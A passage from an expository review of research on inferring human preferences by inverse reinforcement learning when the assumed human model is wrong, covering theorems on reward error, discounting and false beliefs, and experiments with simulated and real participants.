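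In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 0 wants low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 wants high ones. This person's θ is close to 0, but they have a bias that makes numbers within a tiny distance of 1 a billion times more attractive. They pick 1, and from that single choice the machine infers that θ is close to 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the bias hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, so a human model that leaves it out is almost exactly right. The inference still fails because the only choice the machine observed happened to be one that the bias produced.

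Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and they are right about the example. A real bias towards 1 would presumably extend to 0.99, and a larger sample of this person's choices would consist mostly of low numbers. The theorem shows that a model can be close to the person without guaranteeing accurate inferred values, and that any guarantee has to rule out such oddly placed biases.

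### When the reward error stays in proportion

Their second theorem does this with two assumptions. One is that a single θ explains the person's behaviour best. The other is strong log-concavity, which says roughly that as θ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the log of the action's probability falls at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never lead this person to switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

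$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^{2} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; D_{\text{weighted}}$$

where θ̂ is the inferred value and θ* the true one. If the model error halves, so does the ceiling on the squared reward error.

With unlimited data, no model can fit a person's behaviour better than the true probabilities do. Given the true reward parameters θ, the assumed model fits worse than those probabilities by exactly the model error. The inferred θ is the one that fits best, so the true θ can fit worse than it by at most the model error. Because of log-concavity, moving a distance x from the best-fitting θ worsens the fit by at least cx²/2. So when x is the distance between the true and inferred θ, cx²/2 cannot exceed the model error, which is the bound.

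For the shopper, let θ be the advantage of A. With two options, the curvature of the Boltzmann model is p(1 - p), where p is the predicted chance of choosing A. If we assume θ lies between -1.39 and 1.39, c is 0.16. A model error of 0.42 then allows a squared reward error of up to 5.3, so the inferred advantage could be off by up to 2.3. It is actually off by 2, which is within the bound but still makes the machine order the wrong option. To guarantee the right order, the model error would have to be below about 0.03.

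The factor 2/c matters as much as the model error. If people choose the better option 99.9% of the time, c is about 0.001 and the factor is about 2,000. People make few errors when their preferences are strong, so their choices provide little evidence of how strong those preferences are. A slight misjudgement of the error rate therefore greatly changes the inferred strength.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up from the centre is the best move when the reward parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Raising θ therefore makes the move worse and then better again. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its assumptions don't hold could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

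They also work out how large the model error can be for particular biases. Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of d₁ while the person's is d₂. With n possible actions and rewards no larger than R, the model error is at most

$$\frac{2\,n\,R\,\lvert d_1 - d_2\rvert}{(1-d_1)(1-d_2)}$$

A similar formula covers false beliefs about the results of actions. Both formulas give upper limits on the model's error that shrink in proportion to the bias, but the limits are loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is 4.4. A model would have an error that large if it gave a 1% chance to an action the person always takes.

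### Tests with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the pattern holds in practice. In their first tests, a simulated person crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal, with patches of lava in the way and a nearer "waypoint" worth 1. The goal was worth 3, and the machine had to infer this value given only that it lay between 1 and 4. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed past the lava for the goal when stopping at the waypoint would have been wiser. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. The machine's human model included neither bias. In all three grids, the reward error rose with the model error, but less than proportionally.

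They got similar results in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's location from how the pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

In the final test, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players' pooled behaviour and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the machine a series of human models that acted like the imitated players with probability α and like a nearly perfect pilot otherwise. As α rose, the model error and the reward error both fell, and small model errors did not appear to cause large reward errors.

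These results are encouraging, but the inference problems were easy. In each test, the machine was given all of the reward function except a single number, which it had to infer.

### Whether every improvement helps

The theorem gives an upper bound on the reward error, and the error can rise even when the bound falls. Suppose the delivery website preselects A on half of its forms and B on the other half, and preselection adds 2 to the preselected option. The shopper still prefers B by 0.61, so the true advantage of A is -0.61. The table compares three human models, using c = 0.16 and unlimited data.

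| Human model | Model error | Ceiling on squared reward error | Actual squared reward error | Inferred advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores preselection | 0.32 | 4.1 | 0.12 | -0.27 |
| Allows for preselection of A only | 0.11 | 1.4 | 0.52 | -1.34 |
| Allows for preselection of both | 0 | 0 | 0 | -0.61 |

The second model is better than the first by Hong and colleagues' measure and predicts the shopper's orders better, but its reward error is four times as large. A model that ignores preselection makes two mistakes in opposite directions, which mostly cancel out. Correcting only one leaves the other without an offset. If B carried an extra charge worth 1 to the shopper, the shopper would prefer A. A machine using the first model would correctly choose A, while one using the second would choose B and pay the charge.

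So the theorem supports the claim that, under its assumptions, a human model with a small enough error will give a nearly correct reward. It does not support the stronger claim that each refinement of the model will improve the inferred reward.

The test with human players cannot fill this gap because its models were improved by mixing in more of the players' own behaviour, which reduces every error in the model at once and in the same proportion. This guarantees a lower model error but not a lower reward error, so the fall in reward error is a real finding, though it concerns the most favourable kind of improvement. A psychologist who discovers a new bias corrects one error and leaves the others unchanged, as in the second row of the table.

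*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) found something similar with real people. It compared two assumptions a robot could make about someone demonstrating a task. A literal person just does the task well, while a pedagogic person chooses actions to teach the robot. If grass and pavement are equally good, a literal person might walk on either, but a pedagogic person will cross the grass to show that it is allowed. So if a robot assumes the person is pedagogic and sees them walk on the pavement, it will conclude that grass is forbidden.

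Milli and Dragan conclude that a human model with higher predictive accuracy does not necessarily lead to better inferences. In their experiment, sixty people recruited online moved around grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or costly, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would see their moves, and they earned the learner's points as well. The pedagogic model, which assumes that people are trying to teach, came from cognitive science. Its parameters were fitted to such demonstrations, and it predicted them fairly well. But when people were trying to teach, the robot that used this model identified the reward function slightly less often than the robot that assumed they were literal, meaning that they played only for their own points. The difference was not statistically significant.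 Estimating how pedagogic each person was did not help.

They also proved that, whatever the task, treating a teacher as a literal person is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher is trying to help it. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as any other robot, because its assumption is correct. A robot that assumes it is being taught infers more from each action, and it loses more when that assumption is wrong.

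### When two reward functions are close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject squared distance as a measure of reward error because it doesn't track which actions are best. Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change the best course of action, but the new reward function is far from the original by this measure. A reward function that gives A 0.01 more than B is also very close to one that gives B 0.01 more than A, even though the best choice is A under the first and B under the second.

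Their alternative, called STARC, first removes differences between reward functions that could never affect which policy is better. It then scales what remains to a standard size and measures the distance. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that a machine acting on the wrong function will lose only a small share of the most it could lose, and a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible.

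Skalse and Abate also object that real behaviour rarely has a unique best explanation, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. The first objection is more serious, as the discount example below shows. Whether the objection to squared distance holds depends on what the machine is inferring. Squared distance is a sensible measure of error if θ is the position of a landing pad, but not if θ is a table of rewards for everything that could happen to a person.

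One limitation of STARC is that the strength of a preference only affects the score if the reward function covers something else to weigh it against, such as the extra charge. In a choice between A and B alone, both imperfect models in the table above would get a perfect score, because both rank B first.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in the human model are harmless. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), covers only whether two reward functions are equivalent. It proves that a machine can assume any value of β in the Boltzmann formula and still rank every policy correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, as in the shopper's choice.

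If the machine needs only the best policy and not the full ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. The machine still infers the best policy as long as the person's most likely action in each situation is the best one, however the remaining probability is spread over the other actions. The model therefore tolerates many kinds of noise that don't follow the Boltzmann formula. A machine that assumes people always act optimally has no such tolerance for any error.

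Neither result helps with the shopper, because when the website preselects A, the most likely action is to order A even though the best one is to order B. The result about β also requires the person to be equally noisy in every situation. Someone who is careful with pensions and careless with delivery forms has, in effect, a different β for each. A machine that uses one β for both will misestimate their relative importance and may then incorrectly rank policies that affect both.

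Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that, in general, the Boltzmann model tolerates an error only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for someone with a slightly different reward function. The shopper instead behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person who prefers A by 1.39, which is the opposite of the shopper's actual preference.

### Small changes in behaviour

The same paper shows that nearly identical behaviour can come from opposite values. In a continuous human model, such as the Boltzmann model, gradual changes in reward cause gradual changes in behaviour. For any such model, no limit on how far the behaviour can stray from the model is strict enough to guarantee a small STARC distance.

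The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. With β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the model, or in the estimate of how often the person picks A, is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Considering only reward functions above a certain size doesn't prevent this, because adding 100 to the reward of both options makes the numbers large but leaves the person just as indifferent.

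In these examples the person hardly cares what happens, so a machine that gets the preference backwards does them little harm. The mistake is still as large as possible under STARC, because STARC scales every reward function to the same size before comparing them.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The theorem about discounting is harder to dismiss. If the machine assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, about as far as an unrelated function. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

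The proof uses a transformation called potential shaping. Take any reward function R₁ and give each situation s a number Φ(s). Then define a second reward function

$$R_2 = R_1 + 0.90\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the situation before an action and s′ the situation after it. Suppose a person can walk straight to work or stop at a café on the way. Let Φ be 100 at the café and 0 everywhere else. R₂ then adds 90 points when the person arrives at the café and subtracts 100 when they leave. Someone with a discount factor of 0.90 values a loss of 100 one step later at 90, so the two changes cancel and the person behaves identically under R₁ and R₂.

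With a discount factor of 0.91, the later loss counts as 91, so each arrival at the café subtracts 1 point. If the stop is worth half a point under R₁, someone with this discount factor should stop under R₁ and walk on under R₂. Φ can be any size. If it is 10,000 at the café, each arrival subtracts 100 points, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function. If the two discount factors differ by only 0.0001, a Φ a hundred times larger has the same effect.

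Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 and the machine assumes 0.91. Two different reward functions, R₁ and R₂, can lead this person to behave the same way, so the machine infers the same function in both cases. But with a discount factor of 0.91, R₁ and R₂ can rank policies in nearly opposite orders, so the inferred function must be far from at least one of them. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by much more than 0.01, so we can't expect to get the discount factor exactly right.

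The same mistake is much less serious in ordinary cases. Suppose someone is only just willing to accept a loss of 10 now for a benefit five steps later. The inferred value of the benefit is 16.9 with the correct discount factor of 0.90, and 16.0 with 0.91. If the benefit is 30 steps away, the two values are 236 and 169. The second estimate is 28% too low, which is a substantial error, but the machine still correctly infers that the person wants the benefit.

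### Wrong beliefs about what actions cause

Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred values are just as sensitive to errors in how a model represents people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions. If the model has an error in what a person believes about the results of even one action in one situation, the inferred reward function can again be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

They illustrate this with a grid in which the person thinks the floor is slippery. The person expects a step to the right to end straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these results. Another gives -1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person values a step to the right equally under either function. If the rewards for moving left are the same with the signs reversed,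 the two functions produce the same behaviour everywhere on the grid. On a floor that is not slippery, every step goes straight, so the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

False beliefs of this sort are common. The ten Lunar Lander players misjudged gravity, and the traveller in Steinhardt and Evans's example didn't know the café had closed. But the second reward function is strange, because few people would enjoy slipping diagonally and dislike arriving where they meant to go.

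### What restricting the possible rewards would buy

Hong and colleagues also studied wrong discount factors and false beliefs, and found that errors in the inferred reward stay in proportion to errors in the human model. This result depends on their assumption that only one θ fits the person's behaviour best. R₁ and R₂ fit the café visitor's behaviour equally well, so the assumption rules out one of them before the inference starts. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function for the environment, and a single pair like R₁ and R₂ is then enough to make the guarantee fail. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much designers may assume about what people could want.

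Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case, and they discuss how to relax it. If designers know that the true reward function belongs to a narrower set that contains no pairs like R₁ and R₂, the negative theorems no longer apply. This knowledge can be uncertain. If the true function has a 95% chance of being in the set, the machine always picks from the set, and the human model is safe within it, the inference is good with at least 95% probability.

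Such a set is hard to find. A natural restriction is to let rewards depend on the situation and the action but not on the result. This excludes the strange reward function on the slippery floor, but Skalse and Abate show that potential shaping can still produce other pairs that the machine cannot distinguish. A much stricter rule would allow a reward for only one event in the whole environment. A wrong discount factor then does no harm, but only because the best policy no longer depends on discounting. Hardly any human values are that simple, and if the true reward function lies outside the chosen set, the machine cannot find it however much data it has.

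How far a designer can restrict the set of possible reward functions depends on the task. A designer who wants a machine to find a landing pad knows almost everything about the pilot's goal, so Hong and colleagues' theorem is more relevant. For a machine that has to learn what someone wants from their career or their health, nobody can list the possible reward functions with much confidence. A large gain followed by a large loss, or the reverse, is a normal feature of holidays, loans and university degrees, so the odd payments of 90 and -100 in R₂ are not a good reason to exclude it. For such a machine, Skalse and Abate's theorems show that the typical error is not guaranteed to be small, but they do not show that it will be large.

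Two theoretical papers from 2026 also get more positive results by assuming more. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that when a person is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, or noisier than the machine assumes, the learned reward function works in new environments about as well as the one the person was acting on. The proof assumes that a nearby reward function explains the person's behaviour, the condition Skalse and Abate found necessary for the Boltzmann model. That assumption covers small misunderstandings, but not a bias like the shopper's.

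The second, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), studies learning from comparisons when parts of the environment are hidden and the machine has to estimate them. Its bound on the reward error includes a term for errors in those estimates. With the recommended settings, this term grows roughly with the square root of the estimation error, so halving the term requires reducing the estimation error to about a quarter. The proof depends on strong convexity, a condition closely related to the log-concavity that Hong and colleagues assume.

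### A correct model of an inconsistent person

These theorems about discounting all assume that people discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists consider more realistic. Skalse and Abate found a problem that remains even when the human model is exactly right.

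In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (reward -1), then exercise (-16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two stages, the person can go home instead (0). A reward one step away counts for half, and a reward two steps away for a third. Before joining, the whole plan is worth -1 - 8 + 10 = 1, so the person wants to join and exercise. At the gym, exercising is worth -16 + 15 = -1, so the person would rather go home, which is worth 0.

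What the person does depends on how they handle this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person doesn't foresee the change of heart, so they buy the membership but don't exercise. A sophisticated person foresees it and never joins. The claim that people discount hyperbolically is therefore consistent with at least three human models, and Skalse and Abate do not try to determine which one fits people best.

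Suppose the machine has a correct model of the person, including their naivety and exactly how they discount, and sees them join the gym and then go home without exercising. The rewards above are consistent with this behavior, but so are rewards of 1 for joining, -2 for exercising and 2 for the benefits. Under both sets, joining has a total value of 1 to the person beforehand, and exercising has a value of -1 once they are at the gym. A Boltzmann version of the naive person would therefore make each mistake with the same frequency under both sets.

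A machine meant to help the person overcome their inconsistency might plan with a constant discount factor, such as 0.9. With the first set of rewards, the best plan is to join and exercise. With the second, it is to join and go home, because under those rewards the person likes having a membership but gets little out of using it. The machine can therefore predict the person perfectly and still be unable to determine whether to encourage them to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that the same ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where actions matter, whenever the machine plans with a discount function that discounts the next step differently than the person does.

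More varied observations would help, as they do with people who choose optimally. If the benefits of exercise arrived immediately, a workout would be worth 14 to the first person and nothing to the second, so the two would behave very differently. A machine that saw the person only at this gym would lack that evidence.

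## Tests of reward learning with simulated biases and small groups of people

Experiments measure how wrong an inferred reward function usually is, while the proofs about errors in the human model limit how wrong it can be. In most experiments, a researcher programs a simulated person with a goal and a bias, has a machine infer the goal from the simulated person's behavior, and compares the results under different human models. The machine often infers the goal much more accurately when its human model includes the right kind of bias, even if it models that bias only roughly. But the tasks are small, few of the studies involve real people, and in nearly all of them the researchers chose the goal.

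### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed a method for inferring what someone wants that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their test case is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A walker takes the shortest route to the café, passes the farther doughnut branch on the way, and goes in. Someone planning efficiently would have gone to the nearer branch if they wanted a doughnut, or walked on to the café if they wanted to eat there.

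Hyperbolic discounting can explain the route. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and a café meal 19 (made-up numbers), and a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value.

| Position | Nearer doughnut branch | Farther doughnut branch | Café, short route | Café, long way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.67 (5 steps) | 1.43 (6 steps) | 2.11 (8 steps) | 1.73 (10 steps) |
| Beside the farther branch | out of reach | 5.00 (1 step) | 4.75 (3 steps) | out of reach |

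At the start, the café looks best, but one step from the farther doughnut shop, the doughnut looks best. So a naive person sets off for the café and ends up with a doughnut, while a sophisticated person foresees this change in preference and takes a longer route to the café.

The machine uses the route to infer what the walker values. If a doughnut is worth 10, the naive walker's meal at the café must be worth more than 15, or the walker would have gone straight to the nearer branch. It must also be worth less than 20, or the walker would have resisted the doughnut. A machine that allows only for random errors has to attribute the same route to a lot of noise.

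The machine calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise are, given the walker's route. If the noodle shop is on the long way round and is closed, one possible explanation is that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the machine's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the streets and had seen the walker choose the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the short route and avoiding it as the best explanation of the long one. In a second experiment, without this background, 31 people explained the short route in their own words and 40 explained the long one. The machine's three most likely kinds of explanation matched theirs, with temptation below false beliefs and simple tastes. This ranking is reasonable because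 temptation explains these routes only if the values fall in a narrow range. In the example above, the sophisticated walker takes the detour only if a café meal is worth between 18.3 and 20.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The machine gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people also said the walker preferred it. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 percentage points, so it is consistent with an even split.

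### Why researchers simulate people

The walker was a drawing, so there was no true preference to check either answer against. People may share a mistaken theory of temptation, and a machine that matches their judgements would repeat the mistake. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested reward inference on simulated people whose rewards they had written themselves. They explain that researchers who used real people would first have to infer what those people wanted from their behaviour or from what they said. The researchers would have to make assumptions about the very biases under study, and would never find out if those assumptions were wrong.

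This makes the score exact, but it also means the programmer decides in advance which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. A programmer might give the café a value of 19 and treat the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. Another could produce the same steps by treating a doughnut eaten on impulse as a real pleasure, worth more than the meal. If a machine inferred a preference for the café, the first programmer would mark it correct and the second would mark it wrong. A simulation can show whether a machine recovers the values once somebody has separated them from the mistakes, but not whether that separation is right for any real person.

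Experiments with real participants have mostly avoided the problem in the same way, by telling people what to aim for. In Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, for example, players did not choose where to land.

### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Chan and colleagues wanted to compare many biases on equal terms, so they started from one equation for a perfect planner and changed its parts. The Bellman equation gives the value V of a situation s:

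$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r(s, a, s') + d\,V(s') \,\big]$$

For each situation s′ that could follow an action a, the planner multiplies the value of s′ by the discount factor d and adds the immediate reward r. It weights each sum by the probability P of that result, adds up the weighted sums for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Each change to the equation produces a different bias.

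| Change to the equation | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Replace the maximum with a noisy choice | Boltzmann rationality |
| Make good results seem likelier, or less likely, than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| Make uncertain results seem more certain | Illusion of control |
| Shrink large rewards and give losses extra weight | Loss aversion |
| Count the best moment instead of the total | Judging an experience by its peak |
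| Lower d, or ignore everything after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

They also included a form of hyperbolic discounting. The simulated people moved around 20 small, randomly generated environments. Three situations in each environment carried a reward, and each reward had four possible values, so the machine had 64 reward functions to choose from. Chan and colleagues scored the machine by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. A machine that learns nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.2. A machine that becomes confident of a wrong answer and gives the true function a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9.

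When the simulated person had a systematic bias and the machine assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inference was often very poor. Sometimes the machine would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. Accuracy also differed between biases when the machine modelled each one correctly, but these differences were much smaller than the loss in accuracy from using the wrong human model.

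### How a bias can reveal more than rationality

With 30 observed steps, Chan and colleagues found that a biased person could reveal more than a perfectly rational one, provided the machine had the correct model of the bias. This was true for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion, and a moderate degree of optimism revealed the most. They had expected the perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

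A driving simulation shows why. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, and the machine has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the machine learns almost nothing about the weight from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but drives off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. Measured by log loss, watching the seven-step driver left the machine as uncertain as if all four weights were still possible, while watching the three-step driver was equivalent to narrowing them down to two.

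Ordinary noise can also make choices more informative. On a delivery form with nothing preselected, a perfectly rational shopper always orders B, whether B is better by 0.61 or by 5. A Boltzmann-rational shopper with β = 1 orders B about 65% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so how often the shopper errs indicates how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person reveals all of it, given enough observations.

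*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a related result about people who lack information. When a person makes yes-or-no decisions in which either answer could be a mistake, the trade-off they make between the two mistakes is easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain. For example, if a doctor is certain of every diagnosis, their decisions about whom to treat do not show how bad they consider a missed illness compared with an unnecessary treatment. But if the doctor treats everyone whose chance of being ill is above 20% and no one below it, they must consider a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Uncertain decisions can also reveal the exact trade-off when the person decides less than optimally.

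These results concern how much a machine could learn under ideal conditions. Chan and colleagues find them encouraging, since it is probably easier to model people's irrationality than to make people rational. They also say that a machine needs a precise model of a bias to gain from it in this way.

### Getting the type of short-sightedness wrong

In their most useful test for real applications, Chan and colleagues gave the machine a model of the person that was wrong but related to the truth. They simulated two kinds of short-sighted people. One kind counts rewards fully for a fixed number of steps and ignores everything later. The other discounts steeply, with each further step reducing a reward by the same proportion. When the person was of one kind, the machine assumed the other. In both cases, it inferred the reward significantly better than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

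A small example suggests why. A person who looks only four steps ahead takes a reward of 3 that is one step away and ignores a reward of 10 that is five steps away. A machine that assumes the person is far-sighted, with a little noise in their choices, will infer that the distant reward is probably worth little more than 3. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.6 will infer only that it is worth less than about 23, since 3 × 0.6 is about equal to 23 × 0.6⁵. This is vague but true, because the reward is worth 10. If it were worth 100, the person would still ignore it, and the same machine would be wrong, because someone who discounts at that rate would choose the distant reward.

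Chan and colleagues' result is the best experimental evidence that a human model can have the wrong mechanism and still improve the inferred values. This matters because psychologists often agree that a bias exists long before they agree on its form. Skalse and Abate's proof about wrong discount factors doesn't contradict the result, because the proof allows every possible reward function, while the machine in Chan and colleagues' small environments chose from at most 64. Chan and colleagues also measured average performance, not the worst case.

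The evidence covers only one pair of models, and both err in the same direction. It doesn't show what would happen if the machine assumed a bias unrelated to the person's actual one, such as short-sightedness in someone who was optimistic. Boltzmann rationality was also a weak baseline because it could not represent neglect of the future.

### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know which bias to expect might let the machine learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A machine that attributes the missed deadline to impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys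 writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the reward and the planner from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and combined this with each of two further assumptions in turn. In one version, they gave the machine the person's rewards for some of the tasks, and it learned the person's way of planning there and applied it to the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so it began with a model of a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

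The simulated people walked around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of people, each with and without Boltzmann noise: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The machine learned from 8,000 demonstrations, and in the version with known rewards, 7,000 of them included the reward. The score is the reward the machine earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a share of the maximum possible.

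| Human model | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural network, learns planning from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural network, starts from a perfect planner and adjusts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

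Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. But learning the bias required a neural network that only approximates planning, which reduced the reward earned. For the optimal person, a machine that calculated plans exactly earned 98% of the possible reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

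Their conclusion holds for people without noise but not across all twelve types. The exact calculation did very badly with most of the noisy people, so overall it did much worse than the learning methods. It failed more because it didn't allow for noise than because it left out a bias, much like the version of prospect theory without random errors that Plonsky and colleagues tested.

The task also made biases less of a problem. When the simulated people's choices had no random noise, the network that assumed optimal choices did as well as the networks that learned the biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that most of these people eventually reached the best square, and a machine that knows where that square is can go there and stay. The task would have been harder if the bias had kept people away from the best square.

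### Better predictions and worse values

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each version predicted people's moves on new grids with the same rewards but walls in different places. They included a version that learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without starting from a perfect planner. These are the results for the optimal person.

| Version | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
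|---|---|---|
| Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 72% | 3% |
| Learns planning from known rewards | 62% | 87% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal choices | 26% | 98% |

The ranking by prediction is the reverse of the ranking by reward. The low score of 26% is partly an artefact, because several moves are often equally good and the person's choice among them can't be predicted. The first row is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Presumably the network stored what it learned about behaviour in its planner, which left its reward numbers useless to an ordinary planner. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that such solutions exist, and here ordinary training found one. Steinhardt and Evans had warned that good predictions can hide wrong values, and even moving the walls did not expose the problem here.

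### Estimating how noisy people are

Estimating β is a much smaller task than learning a whole way of planning. Designers usually set it to 1 or another fixed value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) estimated it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by asking a person to pursue a reward function that the machine already knew. They chose the β that made the person's responses most likely, then used it to infer other reward functions from five new responses.

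With simulated people who were noisy but otherwise unbiased, the estimate worked almost as well as knowing the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person chooses between two options and picks the one whose reward is lower by 1. With β = 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 27%, so the machine can treat it as a mistake. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, and the machine will revise its estimate of the reward instead. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who are unsure of β to err on the low side.

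Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but their proof assumes unlimited observations. With five responses, β also determines how far a single mistaken response can move the machine's estimate.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people systematic biases but kept the Boltzmann model. Estimating β reduced the harm from short-sightedness and from judging an experience by its peak, but not from optimism. A machine with the true model of the bias often did much better than one that only estimated β. The Boltzmann model matched an extremely short-sighted person's behaviour almost perfectly, but it did so about equally well with every reward function the researchers sampled, so the match could not identify the right one.

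Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person answered five comparison questions and gave five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. For each reward function, they estimated β from the person's responses to the other four. Estimating β improved what the machine learned from the demonstrations, which people gave using slippery controls. It made little difference for the comparisons, which were easy and led to few mistakes. The largest gain came when the machine could choose which kind of response to collect, because comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when people's responses are very noisy. The study was too small to show how large these gains would be in general, and estimating β this way requires people to pursue goals assigned to them, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

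### Options that a person never considered

A human model also has to specify the options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye. The shopper doesn't notice that the same shelf has a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A machine that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

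Preselected delivery options may work the same way. If a shopper never looks past a preselected option A, the choice set contains only A, and the order is not evidence about whether the shopper prefers A to option B. A machine built on the assumption that the shopper weighed both options will count the order as evidence of a preference for A.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained patches of lava. They gave the person one set of possible routes and the machine another, and measured how much reward the machine lost compared with a machine that knew the person's real set. They ran 24 trials for each type of error.

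When the best route was in both sets, the average loss was close to zero. When only the machine's set contained the best route, the average loss was 0.23 if that set also included all of the person's routes. If the machine had left some of them out, the average was 2.06 and the largest loss was 24.7. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so a few large losses produced the high average.

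The inference goes badly wrong when the person's choice looks like the worst one available. Suppose a person knows only two routes, both through lava, and picks the one with less of it. If the machine's set of possible choices leaves out the other route but includes several that avoid lava, the person appears to have chosen lava deliberately, and the machine infers that they like it.

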